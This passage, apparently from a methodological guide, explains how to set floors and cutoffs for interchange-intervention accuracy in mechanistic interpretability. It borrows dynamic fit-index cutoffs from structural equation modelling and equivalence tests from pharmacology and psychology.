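A shared benchmark can settle some of these choices. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that MIB, for instance, pairs each input with a fixed counterfactual input to keep evaluations consistent. Researchers with a new task have to set the pairs themselves, and if they change the rules after seeing a score, they should publish the results under both the old and new rules.

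## Finding the score that would arise without the algorithm

Once researchers have specified the inputs, the swaps and the rule for a match, they can look for the floor, which is the score the same test would give if the network did not implement the algorithm. A network can lack an algorithm in many ways, so there are several possible floors, some much higher than others.

### Swaps that do nothing

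Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 swaps on a network that never makes a mistake on its task. On 800 of them, the algorithm predicts the same output that the network gives without the swap. If the swaps had no effect, the network's output would match the prediction on those 800 and differ on the other 200, so the floor is 0.80.

Now suppose the learned alignment scores 0.90. If it matches on all 800 undemanding pairs, it matches on only 100 of the 200 that require a change. It would pass a cutoff of 0.90 after failing half of the informative tests. Rescaling corrects for this:

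$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.50$$

A rescaled score of 0 is no better than the floor, which is the score from a swap with no effect, and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparative fit index (CFI) rescales misfit in the same way, using a null model in which a questionnaire's items are unrelated. Hardly anyone believes that they are unrelated, so most models easily fit better than the null model, and the floor used here is just as easy to beat.

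The rescaled score is also fairer than a fixed margin. The Mechanistic Validity website proposes a margin of 0.10, which is half of the available range when the floor is 0.80 but only a fifth when the floor is 0.50.

Researchers can compute another floor from the list of pairs alone by assuming that the swap carries over the source's whole answer. In the hierarchical equality task, such a swap of $Y_1$ would give the output the algorithm predicts whenever the base and source have the same value of $Y_2$, which is half of the pairs if equal and unequal objects are equally common. If $Y_2$ never differed within a pair, every swap would match, and a perfect score would be no evidence that the network computes $Y_1$ separately.

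A rescaled score does not distinguish between missed changes and unwanted ones. A raw score of 0.90 could also come from swaps that produce all 200 predicted changes but disrupt 100 of the 800 outputs that should have stayed the same. The rescaled score would again be 0.50, so researchers should report the two match rates separately. Rescaling also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 swaps, an uncertainty of about ±0.02 in the raw score becomes about ±0.09 after division by 0.20.

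The result also depends on which floor the researcher subtracts. The Alpaca study's score of 0.86 for the two-price algorithm becomes 0.72 with the random rotation's score as the floor, and 0.55 with the untrained network's best score. No floor of this kind rules out rival algorithms, because several can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem.

### Floors that need an experiment

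| Floor | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Swap a randomly chosen part of the internal state, equal in size to the learned part. |
| Arbitrary labels | Replace the task's answers with unrelated words and repeat the search on the same network. |
| Untrained network | Randomise the weights and repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer. |
| Random circuit | Draw random sets of connections and score each one like the proposed circuit. |

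In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared the first two on 29 language tasks, mostly grammatical, using Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, a network should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". For each task and layer, they looked for a single direction in the internal state that would change the continuation when swapped, using 400 examples for training and 100 for testing. They measured the change in log odds between the two continuations rather than intervention accuracy.

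Random directions had average effects of 0.05 or less, while directions from distributed alignment search had effects between 3.94 and 10.74. Some of this gap reflects the power of the search. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/2,048 of the squared difference between two states, so swapping it has almost no effect. Gradient descent, however, selected the learned direction from all possible directions because it produced the desired output.

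Arora and colleagues measured that power with control tasks. For example, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", then trained the alignment again. The network would not normally answer "give" after a sentence about a woman, so an effect here comes largely from the search. They subtracted the control effect from the original one and called the result selectivity. The table compares alignment search with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the label from the network's internal state, without using the network's output.

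| Pythia model | Alignment search, effect | Alignment search, selectivity | Probe, effect | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

Alignment search had about three times the probe's effect, but the probe was more selective in every model with at least 160 million parameters. (The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its direction sometimes moved the arbitrary words the wrong way.)

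Because the control keeps the original grouping of sentences, the search can take a distinction that the network represents and connect it to the wrong words. A high control score therefore shows that the search can create the last step from variable to output, not that the network lacks the variable. Researchers who use intervention accuracy can run the same control by counting how often the network's output matches the arbitrary answers.

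Arora and colleagues also found effects in a newly initialised Pythia model, so untrained networks are a useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found activity related to emotion because it did not correct for the many locations tested. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. Parts of the model's internal state correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success.

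A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network are harder to rule out, so chance alone is often too low a baseline. The paper also suggests randomising only one block of the network, rotating its representations at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. A checkpoint from before the network could do the task is especially useful because it shows how much of the score doesn't depend on that ability.

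In related research, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits against random ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had a chosen number of connections. Their null hypothesis was that the proposed circuit outperforms fewer than 90% of such random circuits at reproducing the network's behaviour. They drew 100 random circuits, so a proposed circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level.

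Beating a random baseline shows that a finding isn't arbitrary, but falls well short of showing that it is right. GPT-2 small's circuits for names and for choosing a later year both beat random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But both failed all three stricter tests: whether the circuit performs as well as the model, whether disabling it removes all trace of the ability, and whether every connection in it is necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit without making it less faithful. Only the two circuits that programmers had built into networks passed all three tests.

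### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

All these floors depend on the alignment map, and a sufficiently flexible map can push the floor up to 1.00. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that, if nothing restricts the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Every interchange intervention then matches. The map only has to be invertible and to work on one layer at a time, so that researchers can translate a state into new coordinates, swap some of them and translate back. The theorem makes five assumptions:

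1. The possible inputs form a list, though it may be infinite. Text and digital images qualify.
2. No two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that makes the later layers give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own neuron, the neurons follow the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
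5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second almost surely holds before training for transformers, the design behind most language models.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. In hierarchical equality with shapes as objects, for example, we can give every input a serial number. Each input has its own internal state, so the map can translate that state into three coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. One is for $Y_1$, one is for $Y_2$, and one is spare. If the base is input 7 and the source is input 12, the base's coordinates are (7, 7, 7), and replacing its $Y_1$ coordinate with the source's gives (12, 7, 7).

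No ordinary run produces that combination, so the map's builder can choose which internal state it translates back into. Suppose $Y_1$ is False on input 12 and $Y_2$ is False on input 7. The algorithm then answers True, so the builder picks a state from which the later layers output True. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. There are more such states than combinations to place, so the builder never has to reuse one. Once the builder has placed every combination, the network's output matches the algorithm's on every swap.

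The network doesn't have to compare any shapes in that layer, because the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and turn the chosen state into an output. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap, where translating forward and back changes nothing and the network gives its usual answer.

### What happened with untrained networks

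Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. They compared linear maps, non-linear maps and swaps of whole neurons, using a small reversible neural network for the non-linear maps. On a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, the linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. The non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in all three layers, so their scores didn't help to locate the variables.

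The most complex map still scored above 0.80 in the first layer when random weights replaced the trained ones. That was the best of five runs, but it is far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was the same kind of name completion that GPT-2 small's circuit performs, and the algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. The non-linear map reached 1.00 in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It scored lower on fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task, so subtracting the untrained models' score from theirs would give a negative number.

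The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly before and throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Untrained networks don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. The maps can succeed anyway, probably because a real swap creates a mixed state, and the map can send that state to the required answer.

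Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. One that stores only the first object's identity scored about 0.50 with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because the network's internal states do seem to contain that identity. A floor measured with one map may therefore be too low for a larger map.

### New inputs

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample. With a million inputs, the table for swaps of a single variable could need a trillion entries. A map trained on a few thousand pairs has to fill in the remaining entries by some rule, and the proof doesn't guarantee that this rule is correct for inputs outside the sample.

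Testing on held-out pairs is only a partial safeguard. The non-linear maps scored well on unseen test prompts, but they scored poorly when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. The Alpaca study's untrained network also failed on changed prompts.

Researchers who use flexible maps should therefore hold out whole categories, such as names, number ranges or sentence patterns, and test an untrained network on the same split. If the trained network scores well on the held-out categories and the untrained one does not, the map probably captures something the network learned. Low scores on new categories are harder to interpret, because a large map can overfit even when the network represents the variable and a simpler map would have captured it.

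### What linear maps assume

The usual solution is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotation that distributed alignment search learns, which has far too few parameters to store a table of answers. But this assumes that the network keeps each variable in a fixed set of directions that a rotation can isolate. If the network stores a variable in another form, the search will give a low score to an algorithm that the network does implement.

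Researchers disagree about whether networks use non-linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in clearly non-linear, onion-like layers. It also reports that nobody then knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are a borderline case. Sutter and colleagues list them as evidence against linearity, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can select a plane.

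Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, although the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined towards the linear hypothesis because the linear map's score closely followed the model's accuracy, but they say they cannot justify this formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task. They recommend choosing the type of map case by case.

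Researchers should choose a type before seeing the score and measure the floor with that same type. If the floor is 1.00, no score on that test can support the claim, and the rescaled score can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero.

### Can a swap create the effect it measures?

Even a linear swap can work through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

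$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and only the third carries the signal. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped $h_3$. This works for every pair because the swap uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second, so the direction scores 1.00.

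They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small's processing of names. They trained one direction to carry the order of the names in an MLP layer, one of the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, even though that layer seemed to play almost no part in the task. They trained another in the residual stream, the channel that all layers read from and write to. At least three quarters of the MLP layer's dimensions have no effect on its output, so it has many disconnected directions. In the table, 100% means that the swap removed all of the model's preference for the right name.

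| What they swapped | Preference removed | Intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.000 |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 0.042 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.002 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 0.748 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 0.631 |

One direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. For a direction in the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference, and they regard that direction as genuine.

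Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they applied the test to $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. They removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output. Swapping along the remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also reject the correct unit.

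That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than the original. If we rescale it to full length, as the original test does, the swap gives 5 and $h_3$ passes, but the suspicious direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6, which is better than $h_3$. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this small network, so the reply's conclusion holds even though its arithmetic depends on the scaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the example, because rotating the hidden units exchanges the two directions' roles. They argue that in a real network, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

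Wu and colleagues also pointed to the intervention accuracy of 0.042. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the task right, so they took such a low score as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. They also ran a second experiment, on recall of facts, but trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that this training may have produced directions that only return the source's answer.

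For anyone who judges claims by intervention accuracy, the reply is right about the MLP layer, since no sensible cutoff would accept 0.042. But the three-unit network scores 1.00, and the pathways that Liu and Chen planted in language models also produced high scores, so a high score doesn't rule out an unusual route. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the illusion paper.

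The comparison with copying the whole state reveals overshooting. It can also point to a dormant route, but two real signals that cancel each other would give the same result.

*Parasite Features* (2026) suggests another check. It finds that some linear maps link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable that researchers are looking for. Rotations failed on tasks that needed a more expressive map, but more expressive maps made spurious pathways more likely, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. English verbs don't depend on gender, so researchers can train an alignment to make an irrelevant variable like this control the output, with the same kind of map and the same number of pairs, and use its score as a floor.

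## Computing a cutoff for the case at hand

A floor shows how high a network can score without implementing the algorithm. To choose a cutoff, researchers also need to know what a network that does implement it would score on the same test, since a small flaw in the alignment could easily lower that score to 0.93. SEM methodologists estimate both kinds of score by simulating correct and deliberately wrong models. Hu and Bentler did this in 1999 for one kind of model, and newer methods run new simulations for every study.

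### Two simulations for one model

Millsap proposed custom cutoffs in 2007, but few psychologists could write the simulations they require. *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs* (McNeish and Wolf, 2023) presents software that writes and runs them. McNeish and Wolf compare custom cutoffs to power analysis, in which researchers calculate how many people each design needs instead of recruiting 120 for every study.

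Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic*, explain the procedure for a questionnaire that measures several traits:

1. Fit the hypothesised model to the real data. Keep the estimated loadings, the correlations between traits and the sample size.
2. Add an error. The software takes the item with the weakest loading and links it to a second trait, the one that the questionnaire measures most reliably. The new link is normally as strong as the item's existing loading, for example 0.45.
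3. Draw 500 artificial datasets from this enlarged model and fit the original model to each. The original model lacks the new link, so it is wrong every time.
4. Draw 500 datasets from the original model and fit it to those too. Now it is right every time.
5. Look for a value of the fit index that rejects at least 95% of the wrong fits and at most 5% of the right ones.

McNeish and Wolf tried this with a two-ability model of six mental tests from the classic dataset of 301 schoolchildren. The simulation took about 22 seconds.

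| Index | Value for the model | 1999 cutoff | Dynamic cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.043 | 0.08 | 0.036 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.06 | 0.073 |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.986 | 0.95 | 0.986 |

Under the dynamic cutoffs, the model fails on SRMR and passes on RMSEA, the reverse of its results under the 1999 values. Its CFI, which had looked excellent, is right at the dynamic cutoff.

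Cutoffs can move a long way with the design. McNeish and Wolf also repeated Hu and Bentler's simulation with other questionnaires, looking each time for the RMSEA value that best detected the same error, a missing link of 0.50 between an item and a second trait:

| Loadings | 3 items per trait | 5 items per trait | 7 items per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| 0.75 | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
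| 0.90 | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.062 |

The middle cell roughly matches Hu and Bentler's conditions and reproduces their cutoff of 0.06. With loadings of 0.60 and seven items per trait, a researcher who used 0.06 would usually miss the error.

### How well the computed cutoffs work

McNeish and Wolf tested the method on one-trait models with 8 or 12 items. When the data came from one trait, both sets of cutoffs rejected the model at most 3% of the time. When the data came from two traits, so the model was wrong, the 1999 SRMR cutoff rejected it in at most 3% of samples, and the 1999 CFI cutoff rejected it in 0% to 99%, depending mainly on the loadings. The dynamic cutoffs rejected it in at least 96% of samples in every condition and with every index. For three-trait models that left out several links, the 1999 RMSEA cutoff rejected between 0% and 100% of the wrong models, and the dynamic RMSEA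 cutoff rejected at least 94%.

McNeish's *Generalizability of Dynamic Fit Index, Equivalence Testing, and Hu & Bentler Cutoffs* (2023) then compared dynamic cutoffs, the 1999 values, and equivalence tests, which require evidence that the misfit is smaller than a stated tolerance. Both alternatives classified models better than the 1999 values. Dynamic cutoffs seemed to depend least on irrelevant features such as the number of items, at least in the conditions studied. McNeish helped invent dynamic cutoffs, so an independent comparison would be welcome, but other groups have also found weaknesses in the 1999 values.

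The method also works outside questionnaires. In *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Time Series Network Models*, Liu, Crawford and colleagues adapted it to models of how several variables influence one another over time. Their cutoffs for detecting a missing path were usually stricter than the 1999 values and varied with the number of variables.

A tailored, or dynamic, cutoff often prompts further investigation. Boivin and colleagues analysed a 13-item questionnaire in which 527 students judged how far they had met their academic goals. The model mostly met the fixed cutoffs but missed the dynamic ones, so the team looked for the source of the misfit.

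### When right and wrong models score alike

Sometimes no value meets the 95% and 5% standard because the two distributions overlap too much. The software then looks for a cutoff that classifies at least 90% of each kind correctly, and if none exists, it returns nothing. The software's guide, *Dynamic Fit Index (DFI) Cutoffs for CFA Models*, gives an example with all nine of the schoolchildren's tests and the three-ability model, whose CFI is 0.931. With one missing link of 0.424, the distributions overlapped too much for the stricter standard. With a second missing link, of 0.570, they were well separated. The three-ability model fits the real data worse than even the cutoffs for this larger error, so its misfit is at least as large as that caused by the two missing links.

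Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner deal with overlap differently in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*. They also simulate right and wrong cases, but then use receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which engineers developed for detecting signals in noise. For every possible cutoff, they calculate the share of wrong models it rejects and the share of right models it rejects. They choose the cutoff that maximises

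$$J = \text{share of wrong models rejected} - \text{share of right models rejected}.$$

We can use the same figures to choose which index to rely on. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that an index is worse for a randomly chosen wrong fit than for a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In their examples, they drop any index with an AUC below 0.80.

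One example uses the five negatively worded items of a self-esteem questionnaire, answered by 468 people. The hypothesis is that the items measure one trait, and the simulated alternative is two traits correlated at 0.70. The distributions of fit values simulated under the two models did not overlap, so the chosen cutoffs made no errors. The one-trait model fitted to the real answers had an RMSEA of 0.074, which passed the computed cutoff of 0.097 but would have failed the fixed cutoff of 0.06.

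Another example uses a six-item questionnaire that measures two ways in which people present themselves too favourably. The simulated error is a pair of missing correlations of 0.50 between items. CFI fell below the AUC limit. SRMR was the best index, with an AUC of 0.94, but its cutoff of 0.025 still rejected 14% of right models and accepted 12% of wrong ones. The real model's SRMR was 0.048, so it passes the fixed cutoff of 0.08 but fails the tailored one.

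A cutoff with error rates of 14% and 12% is more useful than no cutoff, as long as researchers publish those rates with it. Otherwise, they might treat it as no less reliable than the cutoff for the self-esteem items.

### Cutoffs based only on correct models

Some methods use only right models and set the cutoff at the value that 95% of them pass. Liu, Liu and Okech (2026) tested this approach in *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*, using simulated questionnaires in which hardly anyone chooses some of the answer options. The questionnaire measured three traits with 15 items, one of which also reflected a second trait with a loading of 0.30. They varied the sample size (250, 500 or 1,000), the main loadings (0.50 or 0.80), the estimation method, the pattern of rare answers, and whether researchers merged the rare options with their neighbours. This gave 324 designs, each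 with 1,000 datasets.

The CFI cutoffs ranged from 0.883 to 0.998 when averaged over the patterns of rare answers, and the RMSEA cutoffs from 0.016 to 0.043. Liu and colleagues then tested whether these cutoffs caught two mistakes, accepting a model only if it passed on both indices. With loadings of 0.50, this rule rejected 8% of correct models on average. It caught 90% of models that merged two traits into one, but only 39% of those that left out the link of 0.30. The detection rate for the missing link ranged from 9% to 74% and rose steeply with sample size. We therefore can't tell which mistakes a cutoff will catch from the fact that it accepts most correct models.

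A cutoff averaged over different designs has some of the faults of a fixed one. Each SRMR cutoff rejected 5% of correct models in its own design, but the averaged cutoffs rejected 17%. In one group of designs, the individual cutoffs ranged from 0.047 to 0.135 and averaged 0.065, which is much too strict for the designs at the upper end.

A more basic problem is that tailored cutoffs turn into tests of exact fit as samples grow, because a correct model's indices get closer to perfect. The cutoffs reflect how much misfit chance could produce, not how much is acceptable. Liu and colleagues applied the method to answers from 2,989 households in Sierra Leone to six questions about economic hardship. After they merged the rare answers, the one-trait model had a CFI of 0.998, an RMSEA of 0.057 and an SRMR of 0.019. It passed all three fixed cutoffs but failed the tailored ones, which were 0.9998,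 0.016 and 0.009. With 500 households, the tailored RMSEA cutoff would have been 0.041.

*The simulation-cum-ROC approach* describes a remedy that Millsap and others had proposed, which is letting the simulated "correct" data contain trivial errors, such as weak correlations between items that the model ignores. The cutoff then allows for trivial misfit as well as chance variation.

### Who chooses the error

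The researcher still has to choose which error to simulate and how large to make it. Simulating a large error gives a lenient cutoff, while simulating a tiny one gives a strict cutoff or none. Critics can fairly object that the choice of error is arbitrary, just as choosing a cutoff directly would be.

The choice is now easier to see and debate, though. Hu and Bentler also chose particular errors, and everyone who uses 0.95 inherits that choice without seeing it. People who know the subject can argue about whether a missing link of 0.45 matters, but few could say whether a CFI of 0.96 is good enough.

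McNeish and Wolf's software chooses the error by rule, which prevents researchers from picking a convenient one. The rule may pick an error that is irrelevant to the claim, but there is some evidence that the resulting cutoffs also catch other errors. According to the guide, the software calibrates one-trait models on missing correlations of 0.3 between items. In McNeish and Wolf's simulation, those cutoffs caught a different mistake, a second trait, almost every time. *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models* (McNeish and Wolf, 2024) extends the method so that a cutoff means the same thing for any type of model. That makes results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how much discrepancy is too much.

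Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner leave the choice to researchers and ask them to justify it in print. This makes the claim clearer, but researchers may be tempted to simulate a larger error when the error rates are too high, which improves the rates by making the cutoff more lenient. In the six-item example, Groskurth and her coauthors kept the original error and accepted the higher rates, because a larger error would have allowed misfit they had already called unacceptable. If a researcher makes such a change after seeing the real score, I'd treat the result as a new and weaker claim.

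They also suggest repeating the analysis with other errors of about the same size to see whether the verdict changes. A more systematic approach is to list several unacceptable errors and base the cutoff on the one that is hardest to detect with the index. This seems right for a strong claim, since a cutoff that catches only easily detected errors offers little protection.

Another weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the simulation starts from loadings the researcher estimated with the model under test. If the model is badly wrong, those loadings may be wrong too, and the simulated "correct" case may not resemble anything real. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their cutoffs as conditional on the fitted model being a reasonable approximation.

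### Networks with known algorithms

Interpretability researchers can use the same method with networks in place of datasets. They need some networks that implement the hypothesised algorithm and some near misses, which solve the same task with an algorithm that someone could mistake for it. Three existing tools could supply both kinds of network.

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so we know which algorithm the network implements. But compiled networks are tidier than trained ones and should score 1.00 with the right alignment. A cutoff based only on them would therefore be 1.00, which is too strict for trained networks. Compiled networks are better for checking that the test itself works.

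Interchange intervention training, the method Geiger and colleagues used on their digit classifier, produces networks with the small imperfections that compiled networks lack. But it introduces some circularity, because it rewards high intervention accuracy, which is also the main evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Networks trained this way probably score higher than networks that learned the same algorithm without it, so a cutoff based on them may be too strict.

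InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, uses a stricter version of this training that also stops the rest of the network from influencing the output. It is designed for testing interpretability methods on networks that have known circuits but look more natural than Tracr's.

A calibration could use the price task from the Alpaca study. A researcher could train 200 small networks to decide whether an amount lies between two prices, half by checking each price separately and half by working from the midpoint of the range, and then score all 200 against the two-price algorithm. Every network should go through the full test planned for the real one, with the same kinds of pairs, the same alignment map and the same search over layers. The search must not use the known location of the variables, because nobody will know it in the real network.

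The number of networks matters more here than the number of swaps. A million swaps on one near miss will measure its score almost exactly, but won't show how much scores vary across near misses. Researchers should also check the cutoff on networks they did not use to choose it. If none of 20 new near misses passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 new near misses with no passes.

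No published study appears to have set a cutoff for intervention accuracy in this way. The closest work, such as Shi and colleagues' study of circuits, uses constructed networks to check other tests.

### An invented example

Suppose 95% of the networks with the two-price algorithm score above 0.94, and 95% of the near misses score below 0.91. Any cutoff between 0.91 and 0.94 then keeps both error rates at 5% or less. A real network that scores 0.93 would pass under some of these cutoffs and fail under others, so the researcher has to choose one before testing the network.

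Now suppose that the figures are 0.88 and 0.92 instead: 95% of the true cases score above 0.88, and 95% of the near misses score below 0.92. No cutoff can keep both error rates at 5%. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, the options are:

| Cutoff | True cases rejected | Near misses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 16% |
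| 0.92 | 38% | 5% |

The familiar cutoff of 0.90 would be wrong about one time in six in each direction. The researcher could instead use two cutoffs, treating scores above 0.92 as support for the algorithm, scores below 0.88 as evidence against it, and scores in between as undecided. Using harder pairs might also separate the groups, and would be better than moving the cutoff until the real network passes.

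Even when error rates are low, many of the hypotheses that pass can be wrong. If researchers test 100 hypotheses and only 10 are true, error rates of 5% will let through about 9.5 true hypotheses and 4.5 near misses, so about a third of the claims would be wrong.

### From built networks to trained ones

A cutoff from built networks applies to a trained network only if the two behave similarly under the test, which there is reason to doubt. A large language model uses the same neurons for many tasks. It may also combine algorithms, as Pîslar and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, whereas a built network usually has one. Alpaca could hardly reach a cutoff computed from small networks that never make a mistake, because it answered only 85% of the price questions correctly.

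Researchers can make the built networks more like the real one by matching its design, width and task accuracy. They can get closer still by fine-tuning copies of the real network, some to use the hypothesised algorithm and others to use a near miss. Each copy would keep most of the original's clutter. But making enough copies of a model with billions of parameters would be expensive, and fine-tuning may leave the original mechanism alongside the new one.

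A cutoff's failures in built networks generalize better to other networks than its successes do. If near misses often pass a cutoff in small, tidy networks, it would be rash to trust that cutoff in a large, messy one. Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways come close to such a case, because the misleading alignments in GPT-2 scored higher than the better ones, and raising the cutoff in that situation makes the test worse.

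Near misses that fail reliably in built networks give weaker evidence for the cutoff, because the trained network may go wrong in a way nobody thought to build. Researchers can partly test for this by calibrating on several families of networks, such as compiled networks, networks trained on swaps and fine-tuned copies. If the families give cutoffs of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, the choice among them hardly matters. If they give 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, averaging them would repeat the mistake made with the SRMR cutoffs, and a score of 0.93 for the trained network would be ambiguous until the researcher knew which family that network resembled.

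## Setting a tolerance and testing against it

Suppose a researcher sets a tolerance, the largest disagreement between a network and an algorithm that would still count as negligible, at 10% of swaps. A score of 0.93 from only 100 swaps isn't enough to show that the disagreement is within this tolerance, because the true score could easily be below 0.90. The usual statistical remedy is an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the true disagreement is smaller than the tolerance.

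### Why finding no difference is not enough

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. A small study may provide no such evidence even if the difference is large. For example, ten matches in ten swaps are consistent with perfect agreement, but a network with a true intervention accuracy of 0.90 would also produce that result 35% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 0.80 would do so 11% of the time.

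Researchers in other fields often mistake a nonsignificant difference for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the researchers had only failed to find a significant difference.

Drug companies used to make a more careful version of the same mistake. To show that a generic drug reached the bloodstream in the same amount as the original, they tested for a difference. They declared the drugs equivalent if they found none and the test had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that this method could penalise precise studies.

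In one of Schuirmann's examples, a difference of up to 20 units is acceptable and a small study finds a difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant, so the drugs count as equivalent under the older method. They would not count as equivalent with a standard error of 2, because the difference would then be significant, even though the smaller error would give much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

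The solution is to reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the drugs differ by at least 20 units. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of +20 or more, and another checks −20 or less. The company can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both. In a study of this size, the estimate must be at least 1.81 standard errors inside each limit. The imprecise study fails because its estimate is 10/6 = 1.67 standard errors from the nearer limit, while the precise study passes at 10/2 = 5.

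Lakens applies the same procedure to a psychology experiment. An earlier study found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments much harsher. In a replication with 184 people, the two groups' averages were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The tolerance was 0.384 points, roughly the effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting. Both tests were significant, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the replication is evidence that any effect is smaller than 0.384 points.

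### Testing intervention accuracy

Intervention accuracy cannot exceed 1, so only one of the two tests is necessary. If $\theta$ is the true intervention accuracy and $t$ is the tolerance, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: \theta \le 1 - t, \qquad H_1: \theta > 1 - t.$$

The p-value is the chance of getting at least as many matches as the researcher did if $\theta$ were exactly $1-t$. For $k$ matches in $n$ independent swaps, it is

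$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-t)^j\, t^{\,n-j}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.10, the null hypothesis is that the true accuracy is 0.90 or less:

| Matches | Score | p-value | Lower limit for the true accuracy (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 of 100 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.872 |
| 96 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.911 |
| 930 of 1,000 | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 0.915 |
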